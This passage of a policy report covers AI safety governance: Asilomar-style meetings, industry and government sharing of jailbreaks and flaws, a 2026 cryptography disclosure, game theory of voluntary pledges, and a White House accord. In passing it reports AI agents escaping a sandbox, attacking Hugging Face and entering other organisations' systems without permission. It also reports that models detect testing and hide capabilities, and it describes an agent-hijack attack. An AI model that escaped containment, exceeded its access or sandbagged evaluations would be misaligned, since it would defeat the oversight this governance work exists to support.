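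They call the consensus "not a policy document", but a companion report comes close to practical rules for AI agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Some of the principles are well established, while safety among many interacting agents is still a research problem.

Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This counts against Barrat's idea that the main problem is scattered knowledge. If developers already have the methods and do not use them, another research meeting will not change much.

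### How these meetings differ from 1975

The people who met at Asilomar in 2017 had not paused their work first, so they could carry on without an agreement, whereas the biologists had needed one before they could resume their experiments. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause six years after writing its principles, the reverse of the order that worked for Berg.

Nobody's funding depended on the outcome of these meetings. Frontier AI is funded not by a public body like NIH but by investors and customers, and none of the meetings gave them a reason to withhold money from a careless company.

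The commercial stakes were much larger in 2017 than at the original Asilomar meeting. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late" for his approach. Blue and Hogan quote this warning in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) to criticise the 2017 conference, where people with large investments in AI helped to write the principles. Commercial pressure has grown since then. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from frontier models rose more than 400% in a year.

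None of the AI meetings produced a table showing which precautions a developer needs to take with a given model. In 1975, a biologist could look up which containment level, and therefore what kind of laboratory, her experiment required.

Blue and Hogan go further and object to the whole approach. The 2017 meeting was by invitation only, and they name prominent critics of the industry who were missing, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. They argue that the meeting drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, and let the industry define the debate. They are right about the guest list, but several of the meeting's principles address present problems, including privacy and the use of AI in courts. Blue and Hogan also give the 1975 scientists too much credit for sticking to risks they understood, since few of those scientists had any experience of epidemics.

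In 2000, several organisers of the original Asilomar conference returned there with philosophers, lawyers and officials to discuss whether its model still worked. They decided that it did not, even for biology, because opinions had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves.

### What the meetings are good for

Defenders of these meetings can reply that setting rules was never their purpose. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Asilomar AI Principles* that such meetings "can significantly improve common understanding". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended in 2017, named the people as his main highlight in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He also argued that AI researchers came from too many fields to have a shared culture, and needed one before they could cooperate to avoid a race.

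Decent evidence supports part of this reply. The Puerto Rico meeting led to research that might not otherwise have had funding. Bengio, Russell and Yao took part in the International Dialogues and later helped to steer the 2026 Singapore meeting, so contacts between Chinese and Western researchers have lasted. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the dialogues with building scientific consensus on extreme risks. A treaty negotiator would benefit from having experts on both sides who already use the same terms.

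The claim about trust is weaker. Any trust the signatories built in 2017 did not give their companies a way to slow down together. Companies can also agree on research more easily than on conduct, because a company can support a research agenda without changing its plans for the next model.

### Calls for a new Asilomar

The idea remains popular. A reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (October 2026) asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like the one in 1975. In a slide titled *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, compares AI with recombinant DNA and calls it "too dangerous to let loose". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes using the field's largest existing conference instead, on the grounds that government summits do not put researchers first.

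The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a meeting on AI and weapons of mass destruction at Asilomar in April 2026, with people from frontier laboratories, US national laboratories and foreign ministries, according to its *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents the seven principles that followed as the start of an "Asilomar Process". One principle is that AI must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which is as definite as anything in the 2017 list. The conference secretariat adopted the principles after the discussions, so their adoption does not show how many participants agreed.

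A new meeting might also find that nobody has the missing knowledge. Eli Pariser, an author and technologist, attended The Curve, a gathering of a few hundred researchers, laboratory executives, activists and politicians in Berkeley in October 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), he describes a friend at a major laboratory who had just heard a rival's alignment plan. The friend said that it was "basically the same as ours" and that nobody had a reasonable plan beyond the next 14 months. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the companies have less to learn from each other than Barrat hoped.

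The spread of the technology is another obstacle. A few companies build the most capable models, which should make an agreement easier than it was among 150 biologists. But Casper and Mindermann estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones. Rules that applied only to the leading companies might therefore protect people for less than a year.

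### What a meeting would have to settle

To write rules as the biologists did, AI researchers would have to agree on several things that the meetings so far have left open:

- **What to classify.** The biologists sorted experiments mainly by the source of the DNA, which they knew in advance. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. The rules would have to use something known beforehand, such as the amount of computing, or require tests during training.
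- **Which precautions go with each class.** These have to be visible to an outsider, for example no connection to the internet, a short list of staff with access, or a shutdown procedure that people have rehearsed.
- **Which tests to trust.** Casper and Mindermann warn that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do. A dangerous model could then end up in too low a class.
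- **What to postpone.** The biologists put off cloning toxin genes. The nearest equivalent might be letting AI systems design their successors without human review.
- **When to relax or tighten the rules.** AI developers would need to decide what evidence would justify loosening the rules, as NIH did in 1978.

The OpenAI incident shows how such rules might apply. Before running the cybersecurity test, OpenAI would have put its agents in a high-risk class because they could hack. That class would have required a test environment with no route to the internet, and an outside team would first have tried to break out of it. If the team had succeeded, OpenAI would have had to delay the test, as Janet Mertz would have had to wait for safer bacteria.

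Researchers could write these rules in three and a half days if they agreed on the risks, but they could not make OpenAI wait. A government or a group of large customers would have to agree, preferably before the meeting ended, to refuse business to developers who broke the rules.

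## Sharing security information between AI companies and governments

AI companies have taken up Barrat's idea of a partnership more fully than his idea of a conference. Six large American companies tell each other about weaknesses in their models, and some of them let the US and British governments test new models before release. In 2026 two of the six told the US government that their models had found flaws in the encryption that protects the internet.

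A security partnership is a standing arrangement in which companies and governments exchange information on threats, flaws and incidents. A company gives up less by joining one than by accepting a safety rule, because it only has to share what it knows. It can also withhold information, usually without anyone finding out.

### How a warning travels

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. The same prompt often works on rival companies' models, so a jailbreak discovered at one company matters to the others too.

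1. She records the prompt, the models it works on and the harm that somebody could do with it. She might equally record a threat, such as an attempt to steal a model, or a near miss.
2. Her company decides how serious the flaw is and who may see it. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red (only the people in the conversation) to clear (anyone).
3. Her colleagues remove customers' details and anything that would show a competitor how they built the model.
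4. They send the rest to a hub that all the members trust. Its staff check the report and pass it on, if necessary without the company's name.
5. Engineers at the other companies try the prompt on their own models and repair the ones that fail.
6. The hub or a government agency publishes a general lesson, usually without the prompt itself.

The last step, publication, is hard to time. Publishing before members have made their repairs helps attackers, but waiting leaves everyone outside the partnership exposed.

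### The older model in ordinary cybersecurity

American banks have worked this way since 1999, when they opened one of the first information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Each ISAC is a hub for sharing threat information within one sector, and electricity companies, hospitals and state governments have them too. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share and requires them to remove unrelated personal details before sharing it.

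Nobody can count the attacks that warnings prevented, so the evidence on how well these centers work is mostly about their activity, and some of it is discouraging. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

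Recipients also need people who can act on a warning. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. They are now responsible for more of their own defence because federal support for the states' ISAC has changed. The Center's pilot with OpenAI will test whether the company's models can help these governments decide which security flaws to fix first.

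The legal protection is also fragile. The 2015 law was close to expiring in November 2026, while a federal AI task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Frontier AI developers have some advantages over a county government. There are few of them, and they have the money and staff to act on a warning the same day.

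### What the companies tell each other

AI companies share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The companies launched it in July 2023 with a mandate to share safety information, but did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year of that time working out what the agreement should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

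The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what members may share:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data
- threats, such as people trying to break into a model or steal it
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at making biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control

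Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can test their own safeguards against a jailbreak that a competitor reported. The limits will be hard to enforce for one of these purposes, safety-specific model development, because safety work may also make models more capable. A company could therefore follow the agreement and still gain a commercial advantage from a rival's report.

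The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, describes the results of sharing favorably and reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the report does not state how many flaws members reported or how many they fixed.

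Companies seem to share information most readily when it protects all of them from an outsider. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to catch Chinese companies that were training models on outputs from the three companies' models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web commentary that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Such training is both a security problem and a commercial one. A company loses nothing by reporting it, but if a company reports its own near miss, rivals can tell customers about it. The Forum's agreement has no separate category for near misses.

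One way around this reluctance is to let a competitor look for the flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies ran safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and both published posts about it. They were looking for problems that their own tests might have missed. Some companies now also let in external assessors.

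### Governments as testers

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Both companies also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that the companies don't have, and they report the faults they find to the companies.

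In September 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually specific account of this kind of sharing. CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had also sent the company more than a dozen reports. This is about as well as a partnership can work, and it helped that a single company owned the product and could fix it.

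Governments can also use what they learn to publish advice for everyone. In October 2026 the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the publication of voluntary guidance on sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It came three months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox.

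A company with security information to report may have trouble deciding whom to tell. In July 2026, the White House announced another group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). It later promoted an AI task force that did not include CISA, the agency that normally works with power companies and hospitals. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the omission could hamper the task force's work with those operators. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal that would simplify reporting by making CISA the lead agency for the whole AI industry.

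### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic's Project Glasswing deals with flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI models. In April 2026, the company gave selected technology companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. It withheld the model from general release so that defenders could use it first.

The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and for each report somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch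 and check that it breaks nothing else.

In Glasswing's defence, the flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them, and attackers with a similar model would have found many of them anyway. The maintainers at least have a head start. But a list of several thousand unrepaired flaws is a target for theft, so a partnership that pays for searching and neglects repairs may add to the danger for a while. Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping a record that its critics can check.

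| | Who takes part | What it covers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | General descriptions, no totals |
| Government testing | Individual companies with CAISI or the British institute | New models, before and after release | Some findings and fixes |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, selected companies and open-source developers | Flaws in ordinary software | A ledger of reports and fixes |

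### The cryptography case of December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge signatures, and no single company could repair the damage, because banks, phones and websites worldwide use the same few methods. Engineers were already replacing some of these methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that should withstand a quantum computer.

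Anthropic published its first discoveries in this area openly in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already choosing new cryptographic methods.

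While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and both companies told the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private conversations began in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. He writes that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company agreed.

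The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December, in official statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be true, because an attack that nobody can carry out this year is still a serious matter for a government that must keep secrets for decades.

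The agencies did not name the affected methods, so people guessed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes rumours that the internet's main encryption methods had been broken and that banks had only days or weeks. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing unrelated papers on post-quantum methods on 30 November, which some readers mistook for the secret findings.

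OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the official post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than planned. They did not announce a pause, and argued that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

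On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it would not say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to a report published the same day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

This partnership worked in private. Two competitors promptly reported serious findings, the government took them seriously, and the findings stayed secret for months. The public warning went badly because nobody had prepared a single clear account for the people who had to act on it.

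### Disclosure without a slowdown

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published in Fortune on 4 December, argues against a pause in research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports care in disclosing a discovery, because defenders need time to assess it and respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have spent decades failing to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also thinks no one can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

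Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies had an obvious interest in citing her. The argument is still good. The government could warn people in December only because the laboratories had looked for weaknesses.

The case against a pause is weaker if the main danger is theft. If China can steal American research, that research might give it an attack sooner than its own laboratories would. A pause could then give defenders about as much extra time as Chinese laboratories are behind, and even six months would help an operator who is replacing old encryption. Defenders also lose less from a pause once they have been warned, since they need to replace the weak method whether or not anyone perfects the attack. However, further research would show how quickly they have to act, and some operators will not spend the money until they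 know. Whether to pause depends on how well American laboratories guard their findings, and they mostly judge that for themselves.

### What members keep to themselves

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its paper that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, which is usually required by law. That would help with fear of the authorities, but a company may also want to avoid embarrassment, and confidentiality does not help much when it is sharing information with its competitors.

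OpenAI published a critical account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the attack had been public knowledge for a month by then. A better test of a company's openness would be whether it discloses failures that nobody outside the company has noticed, and outsiders cannot know how many of those there are.

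The cryptography case may give companies a new reason not to report discoveries. VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's role, describes it as something like "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If a laboratory reports a discovery and is then asked to stop work, its lawyers may want to delay the next report until the researchers are quite sure of their finding. Officials could reduce this risk by saying in advance which findings will lead them to request a pause, and how long it will last.

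### Who is shut out

The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The usual defence is that security researchers always withhold the details of a flaw until users have had time to fix it. A further defence in this case is that operators should switch to post-quantum methods whichever of the old ones is weak, so naming the weak one would help attackers more than defenders. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also gave operators of sensitive government systems a list of encryption methods to find and remove.

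That answers the complaint only in part. A hospital with money to replace one system this year still cannot tell which to choose, and independent experts cannot check the claim that the threat is distant. Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anybody can verify a complete attack by running the code, but a subtler shortcut may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that the proof shows the right thing. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings. The companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence and publish only their verdict on how urgent the threat is.

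Using the NSA as the hub raises a different worry, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. An encryption flaw is useful to it while others don't know about it. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told the company only after someone stole the tool it used. Criminals then used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency urged users to abandon weak encryption, as a defender would, but a foreign government might still wonder what the agency learned in the months before the announcement.

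### A national partnership in an international field

Every company in the Forum is American, and Anthropic and OpenAI described consulting only the US government about what to disclose and when. People in other countries use the same encryption. They could read the December warning and adopt the public post-quantum standards, but they had no say in how long the information was kept secret.

Some sharing crosses borders. Britain's institute tests American models. In June 2026, a group from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that serious AI-powered attacks might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. These countries have exchanged secrets since the 1940s, so their cooperation is poor evidence that rival countries would share information with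 each other.

Defenders of national partnerships reply that a small group of allies can start immediately, and that a group that included China would share nothing useful. They are probably right when the information concerns encryption or stolen models. The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments, but it will struggle to include Chinese developers while its members use it to catch Chinese developers copying their models.

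Other information would be safer to exchange. If a model learned to escape from a common type of test environment, an American company could describe the weakness to a Chinese company without revealing how it trained the model. Both countries would benefit if the Chinese company fixed the weakness. Engineers currently have no hub to send such warnings to.

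## Voluntary safety agreements among AI companies

The leading AI companies have made joint safety promises three times: at the White House in 2023, around a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None of these agreements has a penalty for a company that breaks it. Promises to spend longer on a model's safety are harder to keep than promises to share information. A company loses little by reporting a flaw, but it can lose customers and investors if its rivals press ahead while it works on safety.

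### Why a company might break its promise

Suppose two equally strong laboratories, A and B, have promised to slow down and make their models safe. Each can keep the promise or race. The table gives invented scores for A, which combine its profits with its own losses from accidents. B's scores follow the same pattern.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6 | 1 |
| A races, no penalty | 8 | 3 |
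| A races, penalty of 4, 25% chance of detection | 7 | 2 |
| A races, penalty of 4, 75% chance of detection | 5 | 0 |

With no penalty, A does better by racing whatever B does, because it scores 8 instead of 6 if B slows and 3 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score 3, although each would have scored 6 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow does not change the scores, so each still does better by racing.

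A penalty for breaking a promise to slow down can make slowing down the better choice. Suppose a laboratory gains 2 points by racing but loses 4 if inspectors find out. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1 point, so racing is still the better choice. With a 75% chance, the expected penalty is 3 points, and slowing down is better whatever the other laboratory does. The threshold is 50%, where the expected penalty equals the gain from racing. A heavier penalty can make up for poor inspection. If it were 20 points, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough.

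Inspection can also work without a penalty if the laboratories face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every three months for ten rounds. B slows until it discovers that A is racing, then races for the remaining rounds. A scores 60 by slowing throughout. If A races from the start and B finds out after one round, A scores 8 once and 3 nine times, a total of 35. A would have to hide its racing for more than six rounds to come out ahead. It could still gain by racing in the final round, when B has no time to respond, so the threat of retaliation is weakest when a laboratory believes it is about to win for good. AI companies may come to believe this as their models do more of the work of building their successors.

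Some executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. If they mean it, they fear accidents enough to prefer slowing together to racing alone, and they need only proof that the others are slowing. Inspectors could provide that proof without any power to punish. But nobody can tell from a speech whether an executive means it, which is a reason to also penalize companies that break the agreement.

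The table leaves out laboratories that never joined the agreement. They can race without breaking any promise, which can tempt members to race too. The table also leaves out the public, who would bear much of the harm from an accident, so A's score includes none of that harm.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments include having people inside and outside the company test models before release, publishing what the models can and cannot do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

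*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The method penalizes companies that have excellent security but keep quiet about it, and companies have good reasons not to reveal details that could help attackers. The zeros therefore do not prove that 11 companies left their weights unguarded. But rivals had no way of knowing whether those companies were protecting their weights, and a company that cannot see others keeping a promise has less reason to keep its own.

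The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in May 2024 around the Seoul summit, were more demanding. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and companies from Europe, South Korea and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a framework naming the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds, though each company chose its own thresholds.

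*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved considerably by adopting what their competitors already did. Most frameworks did not specify what capabilities would make the company pause development, although that was the boldest part of the Seoul promise. The scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company's actual conduct could be better or worse.

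In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but published safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The companies had not appointed anyone to settle such a dispute.

### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord also covers models that are no more intelligent than people. Amazon and Microsoft, both members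 of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
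2. **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls work and that colleagues fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. The promise about hacking followed a series of accidents. Besides OpenAI's escaped agents, Mascellino lists an incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

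The accord provides stronger checks than the Seoul commitments did, because it brings in an outside auditor and gives the directors a specific duty. It is weaker on what a company should do with a dangerous model, since it sets no threshold at which a company must stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed, because the auditor has no equivalent of the 1975 containment table to judge them against.

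### Who would enforce it

The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". In other words, he thinks customers and investors already punish companies for failures.

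The evidence for that is mixed. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its agents had broken into other companies that summer, but investors seemed largely unconcerned. But Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", and the company had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

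*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says only that he was considering this, and he named no members. It is unclear whether he set up the group.

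On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others, and to keep America ahead, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That job is different from checking whether six companies have kept their commitments.

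Trump would be an awkward judge of the companies. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

### Critics and defenders of the accord

David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg more modestly called the agreement a start and something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it only a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, and pointed out that companies also innovate in safety. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’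 executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when recent hacking incidents would do more harm with better models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation, because the companies race and the American public bears the consequences. The accord cannot fix that problem, because better internal controls help a company avoid mistakes it wants to avoid but don't change its reasons for racing.

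Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before. According to a New York Times report from the day of the signing, which Basu cites, OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first of the hacking incidents. If so, people at the company noticed the danger, but managers didn't listen to them. A committee of directors in direct contact with the safety staff might have helped, which makes the fourth layer the most useful of the four for a company in that position.

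### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most substantial steps since the accord. Amodei had committed Anthropic to its step about two weeks earlier, so that step was not a result of the accord.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

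Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR can only publish what it finds, and the company decides whether to let it stay.

Redaction also limits what readers can verify. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but a company that wanted to hide something would also give it. Readers have to trust METR, which at least saw the evidence.

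Even so, these assessors provide a check that the 2023 and 2024 promises lacked. Because they sit in on the work, they can notice a company cutting corners long before it releases a model, and can assure its rivals when it isn't. If executives sincerely want to slow down together, this may be most of what they need.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they make AI more capable, though he did not want them to stop. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time, just as they could not learn much about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

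He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors faster and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, would greatly reduce the danger.

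He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The order makes sense, although he says the companies need not follow it strictly. Without evaluators to detect violations, a joint limit would be just another promise. He leaves the penalty to governments and asks them to make the first step compulsory.

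By November he was asking for more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He also explained why he thinks voluntary action can work. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

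If he is right, competition for staff reduces what a company gains by racing, much as a small penalty would. This pressure probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish its risk reports to please recruits, but it would be less likely to give up a six-month lead for them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leading company by making it harder to overtake. But the leader also gives up the most by waiting, so Anthropic's lead also counts a little in Amodei's favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that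 AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

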